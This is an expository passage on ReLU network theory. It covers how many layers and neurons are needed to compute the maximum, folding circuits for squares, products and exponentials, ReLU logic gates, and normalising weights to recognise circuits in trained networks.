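A network that returns only the largest number can drop the smaller number after each comparison. For eight numbers, the first hidden layer computes four pairwise maxima with 12 neurons, the second computes two maxima of these with 6, and the third computes the final maximum with 3. For n numbers, this tree needs log2 n hidden layers, rounded up, because each layer halves the count.

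If a ReLU network can compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers with fewer hidden layers than the tree uses, then that many layers are also enough for every piecewise linear function of n inputs, because Arora and colleagues' proof builds all of these functions from such maxima.

One hidden layer can compute the maximum of two numbers but not of three. Safran proves this, repairing a gap in an earlier proof by Mukherjee and Basu. If one of the three numbers is 0, the function is max(0, x1, x2), and its kinks lie on three half-lines that meet at the origin. One is the part of the line x1 = x2 where both numbers are positive. The kinks of a one-hidden-layer network are complete lines, so this kink would have to continue to where both numbers are negative. But the function is 0 throughout that region and has no kink there. So for three or four numbers, the tree's two hidden layers are the fewest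 possible.

In 2021, Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the tree is as shallow as possible for every n. Haase, Hertrich and Loho later proved this for networks with integer weights. For unrestricted weights, Bakaev and colleagues refuted it with a network that finds the largest of five numbers in two hidden layers, where the tree needs three. In January 2026, Safran listed six numbers as an open case. Within months, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (Ruess, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers suffice for up to twelve numbers. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (Wang and Basu, 2026) independently gave different two-hidden-layer networks for five to eight numbers.

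The advantage grows with depth, as a comparison by Ruess and colleagues of the most numbers that each construction can handle makes clear:

| Hidden layers | Tree | Bakaev and colleagues | Ruess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

Ruess and colleagues show that a ReLU network can compute the maximum of n numbers with at most ⌈log6(n/2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers. Two hidden layers are therefore enough for every piecewise linear function of up to eleven inputs. Arora and colleagues' older bound guarantees this only for up to three inputs.

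### How two layers can replace the tree

The construction by Ruess and colleagues keeps the bottom of the tree. Its first hidden layer computes pairwise maxima. Its second takes the larger of two sums of these, for example

max( max(x1, x2) + max(x3, x4), max(x1, x3) + max(x2, x5) ).

The readout adds up many such blocks with positive and negative coefficients. A single block has kinks where the maximum of all the numbers has none, so the coefficients must make these extra kinks cancel. The kinks in the two halves of an identity circuit cancel in the same way.

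To find the coefficients, Ruess and colleagues used the fact that the maximum does not depend on the order of the numbers. They summed each block over all reorderings of the inputs, so they had to check the formula only for lists in ascending order. In such a list, the maximum of two entries is the one further to the right. Each block then reduces to a weighted sum plus some ReLU terms. The ReLU terms must cancel, and the weighted sums must add up to the last number in the list. These conditions are linear equations for the coefficients, which a computer can solve in exact fractions. For six numbers, the solution combines four kinds of block. For twelve, it uses 16,536 kinds out of about 12.3 million candidates, and a separate program checks the result in exact arithmetic. The researchers stopped at twelve because thirteen was too large for the available computers, but they have no sign that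 it would fail.

The construction extends to longer lists by inserting the network into itself. Suppose 72 numbers are split into twelve groups of six, and the twelve-number network is applied to the twelve group maxima. Its first hidden layer only has to compute the larger of two group maxima, which is the maximum of twelve of the original numbers. A copy of the twelve-number network can compute that in two hidden layers, which replace the first layer and bring the total to three. Each further layer multiplies the length of the list by six in the same way.

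The exact values of the weights matter more here than in the tree, which uses only 1, −1 and 0. Ruess and colleagues show that no two-layer network can compute the exact maximum of ten to twelve numbers if all its weights are finite decimals such as 0.25, although fractions such as 1/3 make this possible. Computers normally store weights in a binary format whose values are all finite decimals, so a stored two-layer network could match the maximum only up to a rounding error.

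For six numbers there is a version small enough to inspect. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, places the numbers x0 to x5 at the corners of a hexagon. Let e0 be the maximum of x0 and x1, e1 the maximum of x1 and x2, and so on round the six edges. The formula also uses the maxima of the six pairs of corners that lie two steps apart, but not those of opposite corners. It reads

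12 · max(x0, ..., x5) = 2(e0 + e1 + ... + e5) + 39 terms of the form |F| or −|F|,

where each F compares some of the twelve pairwise maxima with others. Two examples are 2(e0 − e2) and e1 + e2 − e4 − e5. Of the 39 terms, 21 have a plus sign and 18 a minus sign.

Suppose x0 is 1 and the other five numbers are 0. Then e0 and e5 are 1 and the remaining edges are 0, so the edges contribute 2 × 2 = 4. The six terms like 2|e0 − e2|, which compare edges two steps apart, contribute 8. The other 33 terms sum to zero. The total is 12, which is 12 times the maximum. Myrisiotis found the formula by computer search but proved it by hand. The proof rotates the hexagon so that a largest number is at corner 0, writes the edges as that number minus a gap, and works through the cancellations in a few cases.

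The network built on this formula has 17 neurons in its first hidden layer and 41 in its second. The first layer contains only familiar features, namely 15 difference detectors and the two sign detectors of x1. Together they supply all twelve pairwise maxima, which would take 36 neurons if each had a separate three-neuron circuit. The network uses fewer because it carries only x1 and can recover the other inputs from differences. For instance, it can recover x2 as x1 minus the difference x1 − x2, which two of the difference detectors provide.

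In Myrisiotis's second layer, 39 neurons compute quantities such as the amount by which e1 + e2 exceeds e4 + e5, and the other two form an identity circuit for the average of e1, e2 and e3. No neuron there outputs the maximum of three or four inputs, and the answer appears only in the final sum. Nothing above the first layer therefore resembles a tree, in which each second-layer circuit would output the maximum of a group of inputs and a researcher could trace the largest input upwards. Finding pairwise comparisons in a network's first layer is thus weak evidence about how the network combines them afterwards.

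### Fewest neurons, fewest layers or easiest to read

For the minimum of two numbers, one circuit design has the fewest layers, has the fewest neurons of any one-layer design, and is easy to explain. With longer lists, a design that meets one of these goals may not meet the others. A tree that computes the maximum of six numbers uses 17 hidden neurons in three layers, including an identity circuit that carries one pairwise maximum past the second layer. Myrisiotis's network uses 58 hidden neurons in two layers. He does not claim that its widths are the smallest possible, and the smallest widths for two hidden layers are still unknown.

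For twelve numbers the contrast is much greater. A tree needs 35 neurons in four layers. Taken literally, the formula by Ruess and colleagues sums over all orderings of the twelve inputs, and their upper limit for the second layer works out to about 24 trillion neurons. They call this limit crude, and they designed the search to save layers, not neurons.

Some of the extra width is unavoidable. Safran proved that any network with two hidden layers that computes the maximum of d numbers has a layer of at least about d²/8 neurons. The proof treats the inputs as points in a graph with every pair connected. Each first-layer neuron can remove at most one connection. If there are too few neurons, some three inputs remain connected to one another. The other inputs can then be set so that no first-layer neuron switches on or off while these three vary. The second hidden layer would have to find the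 largest of the three alone, which one hidden layer cannot do.

For 1,024 numbers, the bound is 130,815 neurons in one layer. A tree for the same list has 3,069 neurons in ten layers, the widest of which has 1,536. Safran's bound falls as layers are added. For large enough d, the required width grows at least in proportion to d^(4/3) with three hidden layers and d^(8/7) with four.

These bounds would hold even if depth barely affected what a network can represent. Ruess and colleagues conjecture that two hidden layers suffice for every piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs. This is the opposite extreme from the 2021 conjecture, and Hertrich co-wrote both, as well as the refutation of the first. Wang and Basu point out in the new conjecture's favour that nobody has found a piecewise linear function that needs more than two hidden layers. The evidence still consists of separate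 solutions for short lists, and no general pattern yet explains why they exist. Ruess and colleagues expect that proving or disproving the conjecture will need new theoretical ideas.

If "optimal" means the fewest neurons, finding the optimal network can be hard. In *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, a preprint from October 2026, Lee studies the smallest number of hidden neurons with which a two-hidden-layer network can approximate a given ReLU network within a given error tolerance. Lee proves that finding this number is NP-hard, even with one input and one output. A fast method that always found it would also solve thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

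In the proof, Lee constructs a network for each logical formula. If no choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, the network's output is close to zero everywhere. If some choice does, the output has a plateau of height 1. A network with no hidden neurons approximates the nearly-zero function well enough, but with d inputs, approximating the plateau requires at least d + 2 hidden neurons. Anyone who knew the smallest size of an adequate approximation would therefore know whether the formula has a solution. The construction combines two nonnegative quantities u and v with the circuit ReLU(u − ReLU(u − v)), which computes their minimum.

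Lee's result means that no efficient general procedure can be expected to certify a network as the smallest. It concerns the worst case over all given networks, and the difficulty comes from working out what a complicated network computes. The result does not rule out a proof for one particular function, such as the three-neuron proof for the minimum, or show that the maximum of six numbers is a hard case.

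Finding some exact network is much easier. *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (Chen, Garudadri and Rao, 2022) gives an efficient algorithm that takes a list of a function's linear pieces and returns a network that computes the function exactly. The number of hidden neurons grows at most with the square of the number of pieces. The general bound for two pieces is 11 hidden neurons, but the minimum of two numbers, which has two pieces, needs only three.

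## Squares, products and polynomials built from one folding circuit

Unlike the minimum and maximum, the square x² is not piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can only approximate it, and only over a bounded range. Beyond that range, the network's outermost pieces continue in straight lines while the parabola curves away from them.

The simplest approximation joins points on the parabola with straight lines. Across any interval of width h, the line lies above the parabola by at most h²/4, reached at the midpoint. Halving every interval therefore divides the largest error by four. In a network with one hidden layer, halving the intervals also doubles the number of neurons, because each kink needs its own neuron. A deeper network can double the number of pieces with only three more neurons by folding its input.

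### The hat function and repeated folding

The hat function g rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is 0 everywhere else. Three neurons compute it:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2·ReLU(x − 1).

For example, g(0.8) = 1.6 − 1.2 + 0 = 0.4. The third neuron outputs 0 for every x up to 1, so two neurons are enough for inputs between 0 and 1. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) drops the third neuron and applies another ReLU to the sum of the first two, so the output is also 0 for x above 1.

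The hat function g gives x and 1 − x the same output. It folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches the result back to its original length. If a second copy of g receives the output of the first, it traces a complete hat as x goes from 0 to 1/2, because g(x) rises from 0 to 1. It traces another as x goes from 1/2 to 1, because g(x) falls back to 0. The graph of g(g(x)) therefore has two teeth. Each further copy doubles the number, so g applied s times, written g_s, has 2^(s−1) teeth.

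This also works if the hat has curved sides. Telgarsky's follow-up paper, *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016), shows that any continuous function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 and then falls steadily back to 0 has two peaks when composed with itself.

Adding two piecewise linear functions with m and n pieces gives at most m + n pieces, but composing them can give as many as m·n. Telgarsky used this to prove that some tasks need either many layers or very wide ones. A network with two neurons in each of 2k layers can label 2^k evenly spaced points alternately 0 and 1 without error. For k = 23 (about 8.4 million points), every network with two layers of at most 512 neurons each gets at least a sixth of the labels wrong.

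### The square

Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that these sawtooth functions are exactly the corrections that a straight-line approximation of x² needs. Let f_m be the function that joins the points of the parabola at all multiples of 1/2^m between 0 and 1. The coarsest version is f_0(x) = x. Going from f_(m−1) to f_m adds a point in the middle of each interval, where the line drops by h²/4 = 1/4^m. The drop is zero at the old points, has the same size at every new point, and is straight in between. It therefore equals g_m(x)/4^m, which gives

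f_m(x) = x − g_1(x)/4 − g_2(x)/16 − ... − g_m(x)/4^m.

The result is never below x², and it exceeds x² by at most 2^(−2m−2). At x = 0.8, where x² = 0.64, the first four steps are:

| m | g_m(0.8) | Correction | f_m(0.8) | Largest error on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.00625 | 0.64375 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.003125 | 0.640625 | 0.0010 |

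The network can subtract the corrections while it folds. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) uses two neurons per layer for the sawtooth and a third for the running approximation. One way to write the weights is to let a, b and c be the three neurons of layer s, with a = x, b = ReLU(x − 1/2) and c = x in the first layer. The next layer then computes

```
a' = ReLU(2a - 4b)
b' = ReLU(2a - 4b - 1/2)
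c' = ReLU(c - (2a - 4b)/4^s)
```

For x = 0.8, the three layers hold (0.8, 0.3, 0.8), (0.4, 0, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.65), and the readout gives 0.65 − 0.4/64 = 0.64375. The weights into a' and b' are the same in every layer, and only those into c' change. The running approximation is never negative, so one neuron can carry it. The network in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) instead carries x unchanged in a parallel channel and has at most five neurons per layer.

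Since a and c are equal in the first layer, one neuron can compute both there, so m folds take 3m − 1 neurons. A network with one hidden layer can compute the same f_m between 0 and 1, but it needs 2^m neurons. For m = 3, both networks need eight neurons. For m = 10, where the error is at most 0.00000024, the folding network needs 29 neurons and the single-layer network needs 1,024.

If depth can grow as the error ε shrinks, a network can approximate the square with a number of neurons proportional to ln(1/ε). No fixed depth can match this rate. Yarotsky proved that with k hidden layers, the number of neurons needed to approximate any smooth function that is not a straight line to within ε grows at least in proportion to ε^(−1/(2k)). Huybrechs credits the squaring circuit to Telgarsky, but Telgarsky's 2015 note contains only the sawtooth. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* credits Yarotsky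 with linking the sawtooth to the square.

*On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions* (2024) extends the circuit to inputs between −1 and 1 by feeding it |x|, which the two sign detectors supply. For inputs between −A and A, the network can compute A²·f_m(|x|/A), but this multiplies the error by A². The error bound in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network* (2019) contains the same factor. With A = 10 and m = 3, the error can reach 0.39, and bringing it back below 0.0039 takes four more folds.

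### Products from squares

Multiplication needs no new circuit, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

Yarotsky uses three copies of the squaring circuit. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, their sum can be as large as 2, so the network has to square (x + y)/2 and multiply the result by 4. For 0.8 × 0.4 with m = 3, the copies square 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and return 0.3625, 0.64375 and 0.1625. The product is

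(4 × 0.3625 − 0.64375 − 0.1625)/2 = 0.321875,

compared with the exact answer of 0.32. All three squares are slightly too large, but two of them enter with a minus sign, so their errors partly cancel. The error of the product is at most 2^(−2m−1), or about 0.0078 here.

This version incorrectly gives 0.003125 for 0.8 × 0. Yarotsky avoids this error by dividing x + y, x and y all by 2M before squaring, where |x| and |y| are at most M. When y = 0, the first two squares are then identical and cancel exactly. (His printed formula multiplies the result by M²/8, but the correct factor is 2M².) This scaling increases the worst-case error, and 0.8 × 0.4 now gives 0.3125.

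Two squaring circuits are also enough to compute a product, because xy = ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)². In the example this gives 0.3625 − 0.04375 = 0.31875, and the product is again exactly zero when either input is zero. The second circuit takes |x − y|/2 as its input, which a pair of difference detectors can compute.

Yarotsky's construction for general smooth functions relies on product circuits that output exactly zero when one factor is zero. He covers the input range with overlapping bumps, each piecewise linear and nonzero only near its own centre. Near each centre he approximates the function by a polynomial, and product circuits multiply each polynomial by its bump. Nearly all the bumps are zero at any given input, so if their products were only approximately zero, thousands of small errors could add up.

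### Higher powers and accumulated errors

A network can compute x³ by squaring x and multiplying the result by x. It has to carry x past the squaring layers, using an identity circuit if x can be negative.

Errors from the first step pass into the second. At x = 0.8 with m = 3, the network computes the square as 0.64375, which is 0.00375 too large. Multiplying by 0.8 reduces this error to 0.003. The first product circuit above adds an error of about 0.0026, so the network returns 0.5176 instead of 0.512.

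Poggio (2025), in *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality*, a note that lists GPT-5 as co-author, gives a general bound. Suppose a computation has L steps, each step has an error of at most ε, and each step can magnify differences in its input by a factor of at most K. The final error is then at most

(1 + K + K² + ... + K^(L−1)) · ε.

Squaring a number between 0 and 1 can double a small error in it, so K = 2. Computing x⁸ by squaring three times can therefore produce an error up to seven times that of one squaring. In Yarotsky's chains of products, every factor has size at most 1, so K = 1 and the errors only add up. He also gives each product circuit a wider input range than the exact values need, because an approximate product may exceed 1 and the next circuit must still handle it.

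Folding magnifies differences, since g has slope ±2 and g_s has slope ±2^s. If x is off by 0.001, g_10(x) can be off by about 1. This error barely affects the squaring circuit, because the circuit divides g_10 by 4^10, more than a million.

### Folding other functions

Huybrechs asks why the square has such a compact circuit and whether other functions do too. He folds the input without stretching it. The first fold reflects numbers greater than 1/2 about 1/2, replacing x with 1 − x. The second and third folds do the same about 1/4 and 1/8. For x = 0.8, the results are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05. The folded inputs lie in an interval small enough for a straight line to approximate the function accurately. The network computes that line, then undoes the folds one by one. For the square, undoing the first fold uses (1 − x)² + 2x − 1 = x². With the right starting line, the result for x = 0.8 is again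 0.64375.

This method works for the square because reflecting x changes x² only by a linear function. Huybrechs extends it to functions with more complicated reflection formulas by computing two or more functions together. For exponentials he keeps both e^x and e^(−x), since e^(c−x) = e^c · e^(−x). Three folds for e^0.8 work as follows:

1. At 0.05, the straight lines 1 + x and 1 − x give 1.05 for e^0.05 and 0.95 for e^(−0.05).
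2. Since 0.2 = 0.25 − 0.05, multiplying by stored constants gives e^0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 1.2198 for e^0.2 and e^(−0.25) × 1.05 ≈ 0.8177 for e^(−0.2).
3. The second fold left 0.2 unchanged, so there is nothing to undo.
4. Since 0.8 = 1 − 0.2, the result for e^0.8 is e × 0.8177 ≈ 2.2229. The exact value is about 2.2255.

The multiplications are by constants, so ordinary weights perform them. The hard part is choosing whether to reflect, because this depends on the input. Suppose v is a quantity that is zero at the fold, and the network should return v to the right of the fold and 0 to the left. Let t be the signed distance from the fold, and choose a constant β so that βt is above v on the right and below it on the left. Then

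ReLU(βt) − ReLU(βt − v)

gives the correct answer on both sides. It has the same form as the two-neuron circuit for the minimum of nonnegative numbers, ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1). Identity circuits carry t from the folding layers to the layer that undoes the fold.

Sine and cosine work the same way, using the formulas for cos(c − x) and sin(c − x). The sawtooth can then extend the interval of inputs that the cosine network covers. Cosine is symmetric about 0 and π, so folding a longer interval onto [0, π] does not change its value. Ten folding layers in front of the network make the interval 1,024 times longer.

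Huybrechs folds the powers x², x³, ..., x^d together, which takes fewer layers than a chain of multiplications. His largest such network, with 25 folds and powers up to x^10, has depth 52 and width 68. He also builds a product circuit that uses no squares. It folds x and y in turn, and L folds of each reduce the error to the order of 4^(−L), compared with 2^(−L) when only x is folded.

### Replacing gates with small networks

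The product circuit comes from breaking multiplication into simpler operations and replacing each with a ReLU circuit. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) generalize this method in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*. They start from a diagram of elementary operations, or gates, with arrows showing which gates use each result. They replace each gate with a standard small ReLU network and keep the arrows as connections, so the final network's size depends on the number and type of gates.

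If 0 means false and 1 means true, the logical gates are very small:

| Gate | Output is 1 when | ReLU circuit |
|---|---|---|
| NOT a | a is 0 | ReLU(1 − a) |
| a AND b | both are 1 | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
| a OR b | at least one is 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) |
| a XOR b | exactly one is 1 | ReLU(ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)) |

The XOR circuit is Telgarsky's two-neuron hat function applied to (a + b)/2, with its neurons rescaled. The average is 0, 1/2 or 1, and the hat function maps these to 0, 1 and 0. The same folding circuit appears in a logic gate and in an approximation of x².

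*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) points out a similar overlap between AND and NOR, which outputs 1 when both inputs are 0. Each is a single neuron applied to the sum of the inputs, and only the signs and bias differ. In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026), an algorithm learns a logical rule from part of its truth table, and the rule is then converted into a network that makes the same predictions. The formulas for the network's gates are guaranteed only for inputs of exactly 0 or 1.

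That condition is important because small deviations can grow. If both inputs of an AND gate are 0.9, its output is 0.8, and the next three layers of gates output 0.6, 0.2 and 0. A tree with sixteen inputs of 0.9 therefore returns 0, although rounding the inputs first would give 1. Each gate doubles the shortfall from 1 until the output reaches 0, which is Poggio's bound with K = 2.

A gate's inputs must also be available at the same layer. In (a AND b) XOR c, an identity circuit can carry c forward unchanged while the AND gate runs. Kratsios and colleagues include an identity circuit in their list of gates.

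The list also includes minimum and addition, which are enough to find the shortest routes between all pairs of k places. A network built from these operations repeatedly takes the smaller of the best known distance between two places and the distance via a third. Kratsios and colleagues show that the number of nonzero weights it needs is at most proportional to k³.

They also obtain exact multiplication for numbers stored with a fixed number of binary digits. One network splits each number into its digits, and logic gates then compute the product from them. This does not contradict the limit on smooth functions, because the network has to be correct only at finitely many inputs. But the network can be very large. For numbers up to about 2,048 in steps of 1/1,024, their size limit for the digit-extracting network is about 2.9 million neurons per layer. Yarotsky's approach with ten folds needs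 only 87 neurons to multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 with an error below one millionth.

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but they do not show which weights training will find. Kratsios and colleagues assume unlimited perfect data and idealised training. They also prove that a network can represent any function on a digital computer without the gates above, by giving each possible input its own spike, like a lookup table. For the square with m = 3, a folding network and a single-layer network compute the same function with eight neurons each, so a preference for small networks would not favour folding. Huybrechs treats trainability as a largely separate question. His networks rely on reflection formulas that he knew in advance, and he leaves open whether similar circuits could be found from data alone.

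## How to recognise a circuit from the weights

The circuits described so far came with formulas, but a researcher examining a trained network has only its weights, and the same circuit can have very different weights in two networks. For networks with one hidden layer, a short procedure removes the differences that do not affect what the circuit computes and lists the parts, which researchers can then name, test and compare.

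### From a weight matrix to a list of parts

Much of the difficulty in recognising a circuit comes from rescaling, which leaves the network's function unchanged because ReLU(ct) = c·ReLU(t) for every positive c. Reordering the neurons also changes nothing, provided each one keeps its own weights. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) therefore normalises the weights before comparing networks. The steps below put a one-hidden-layer network into a normal form, which removes the differences due to scaling and ordering, and then show how to read the circuit from it.

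1. Delete every neuron that cannot affect the output, either because its readout weights are all zero or because it never switches on. If the inputs have known limits, the largest total a neuron can reach is easy to find by setting each input to whichever limit raises the total. If this largest total is zero or less, the neuron never fires. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero gives a constant, which belongs in the output constant.
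2. Divide each remaining neuron's incoming weights and bias by its largest absolute incoming weight, and multiply its readout weights by the same number.
3. Merge neurons with identical incoming weights and biases by adding their readout weights. If the sum is zero, delete the neuron.
4. Write down the equation of each neuron's kink.
5. Pair neurons that share a kink but face opposite ways.
6. Name each pair and each single neuron by its formula.
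7. To compare two networks, match the two lists within a stated tolerance.

The standard length in step 2 is a convention. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, scale each neuron's weights to Euclidean length 1. Dividing by the largest absolute weight instead gives rounder numbers, since (−3, 3) becomes (−1, 1) rather than about (−0.707, 0.707).

The pairs in step 5 need a little algebra. Let the two neurons be ReLU(t) with readout weight a and ReLU(−t) with readout weight b. Since ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t,

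a·ReLU(t) + b·ReLU(−t) = (a + b)·ReLU(t) − b·t.

As with the sign detectors, the pair is an identity circuit that outputs a·t if its readout weights a and b satisfy a + b = 0, and it computes a multiple of |t| if a = b. With any other readout weights, it outputs a multiple of the weighted sum t plus a multiple of |t|, which bends the output at t = 0.

The same formula gives a second list, with one entry per kink instead of one per neuron. We choose a direction for each kink, such as the one that makes the first nonzero weight positive, and rewrite every neuron that faces the other way. The network then becomes a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, plus one ReLU for each kink visible in the output. Two one-hidden-layer networks compute the same function for all inputs exactly when these second lists are equal. The function determines the coefficient of each ReLU, which is the change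 in slope across its kink. Once those terms agree, only the weighted sum and the constant remain to be compared.

### The minimum in disguise

Consider a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons, no biases, and the weights in the first two columns.

| Incoming weights | Readout weight | Divide by | Normalised weights | Normalised readout | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.5 | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | ReLU(x2) |
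| (0, −0.5) | −2 | 0.5 | (0, −1) | −1 | ReLU(−x2) |
| (−3, 3) | −1/3 | 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | ReLU(x2 − x1) |

The first two neurons share the kink x2 = 0, face opposite ways, and have readout weights that add up to zero, so they form an identity circuit for x2. The third is a difference detector with readout weight −1. Together, the three neurons form the minimum circuit derived earlier.

A second network has five neurons and needs the other steps too.

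| Incoming weights | Bias | Readout weight | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | ReLU(x1), readout 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 | ReLU(−x1), readout −1 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | −0.2 | ReLU(x1 − x2), readout −0.4 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | −1.2 | ReLU(x1 − x2), readout −0.6 |
| (1, 3) | −2 | 0 | deleted |

The third and fourth neurons merge into one difference detector with readout weight −1. This leaves the mirror version of the minimum circuit, which carries x1. The two networks' neuron lists share no entries, but their kink lists are identical because both networks reduce to x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). The networks therefore compute the same function with different circuits.

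With trained weights, the classification depends on the chosen tolerance. A neuron with incoming weights (−2.9, 3.1) normalises to about (−0.935, 1), which counts as a difference detector at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05. At x1 = x2 = 10, the normalised neuron outputs about 0.65, while an exact difference detector outputs 0.

### Checking the reading

Checking a few inputs can prove that a reading of the weights is correct for infinitely many. With n inputs, a flat piece is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it has n + 1 unknown numbers. Its values at n + 1 points determine these numbers if the points are in general position, meaning that no single hyperplane contains them all. With two inputs, for example, three points that are not on one line are enough. If the network and the proposed function are both flat on a region and agree at n + 1 such points in it, they agree throughout the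 region.

In the first network, the kinks x2 = 0 and x1 = x2 divide the plane into four wedges, and min(x1, x2) is linear on each. To determine the function on a wedge, it is enough to know its values at the origin and at one other point on each of the two edges. All the wedges share the origin, and neighbouring wedges share an edge, so five points are enough for all four.

| (x1, x2) | Network output | Minimum |
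|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1/3 × 3 = −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 × 0.5 = −1 | −1 |

These five agreements prove that the network computes the minimum for every pair of numbers. If we didn't know where the kinks were, a thousand random test points would not prove this, because they could all miss one of the linear pieces. The kinks of the proposed function must also lie on the region boundaries, because otherwise that function could bend inside a region.

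The same idea gives the worst-case error of an imperfect network. The difference between the network and the proposed function is linear on each piece, so over a bounded range the largest error occurs at a corner of a piece. For example, if the readout weight is −0.333 instead of −1/3 and the inputs lie between −10 and 10, the largest error is 0.02, at x1 = −10 and x2 = 10.

Removing single parts tests the reading in a different way. It predicts both that the output will change and for which inputs. Setting one neuron of the first network to zero gives the following outputs:

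| Removed neuron | Output at (2, 5) | Output at (5, 2) | Output at (−3, −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | −7 |
| ReLU(x2) | −3 | 0 | −7 |
| ReLU(−x2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(x2 − x1) | 5 | 2 | −7 |

Without the difference detector, the network returns x2, which is wrong only when x2 is the larger number. Without ReLU(−x2), the network fails only when x2 is negative. The formulas already imply these results in a network this small, but in a larger one, removing a neuron can show that it was mislabelled, because the network would then fail on different inputs than expected.

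Copies of a neuron distort this test. In the second network, the correct output at (5, 2) is 2. Removing one copy of the difference detector gives 3.2 and removing the other gives 3.8, so each looks only partly responsible. Removing both gives 5, which is x1, as the reading predicts. Merging copies before removing anything avoids this problem.

### Freedoms that normalisation leaves

Some changes to the weights preserve the function but survive normalisation. The identity circuit has such a freedom, since

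x = ReLU(x + c) − ReLU(−x − c) − c

holds for every c. With c = 5 and x = −7, for example, it gives 0 − 2 − 5 = −7. Each c puts the shared kink somewhere else, so a comparison of neuron lists counts these versions as different. The kink list counts them as equal, because the kink cancels in the output.

Several neurons can also reverse direction together. Consider three difference detectors arranged in a cycle:

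ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x3) + ReLU(x3 − x1).

Replacing each ReLU(t) with ReLU(−t) subtracts t from the output, but the three differences add up to zero, so the function stays the same. At (3, 1, 0) the original gives 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and the reversed version gives 0 + 0 + 3 = 3. Both compute the largest of the three numbers minus the smallest. The function bends along three planes, so a one-hidden-layer network needs at least three neurons to compute it. The function therefore has two equally small circuits that share no neurons, although this time every bend is visible.

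Limited training data also allow different weights to produce the same outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) points out that one can change the first layer's weights in any direction that the input data never use without affecting the outputs on those data. If a third input always equals the first in the training data, then incoming weights of (1, −1, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (3, −1, −2) all give x1 − x2 on those data. They give different results as soon as x1 and x3 differ. Someone reading the weights would give three different names to features that are equivalent during training.

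### Three standards of sameness

These examples call for three standards for saying that two networks contain "the same" part. The strictest is equal normal form, where the neurons and their readout weights match after normalisation. A looser standard is equal function of the part, where the part computes the same quantity from the inputs even if its neurons differ. The third is equal role in the whole, where the part makes the same contribution to the larger computation.

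| Two parts to compare | Equal normal form | Equal function | Equal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2·x2) with readout 0.5, and ReLU(x2) with readout 1, each in a minimum circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identity circuits for x2 with c = 0 and c = 5, each in a minimum circuit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identity circuits for x2 and for x1, each in a minimum circuit | No | No | Yes |
| −ReLU(x2 − x1) in a minimum circuit and in the two-neuron subtraction circuit | Yes | Yes | No |

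In the third row, both identity circuits supply the number from which the network subtracts a correction. In the last row, the neuron is identical in both networks. It supplies the whole correction in the minimum circuit, but only the negative half of a signed number in the subtraction circuit, where another neuron supplies the positive half.

Equal normal form implies equal function, but equal function does not imply equal role, or vice versa. A claim of recurrence can therefore be true under one standard and false under another. Osier's claim about the minimum holds under the strictest standard for single neurons, because the difference detector in the minimum circuit also occurs in the subtraction circuit. This does not show that the minimum network performs a subtraction and then uses the result.

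### When the outputs determine the weights

If only one circuit could compute a given function, studying the function would be enough to identify the circuit. Several theorems describe when a function determines its circuit, except for the order and scale of the neurons. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) defines two sets of weights as equivalent if reordering and rescaling neurons can turn one into the other. Mathematicians call any other change to the weights that preserves the function a hidden symmetry.

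Rolnick and Körding showed how to recover a deep network from only its inputs and outputs. Their algorithm moves along straight lines through the input space and searches for kinks, where the slope of the output changes. It fits a hyperplane to each kink and tests whether the kink continues along the whole hyperplane. If it does, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron and gives that neuron's weights up to scale and sign. The kinks of later neurons bend where they cross the kinks of earlier ones, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two neurons. This step also determines the missing signs.

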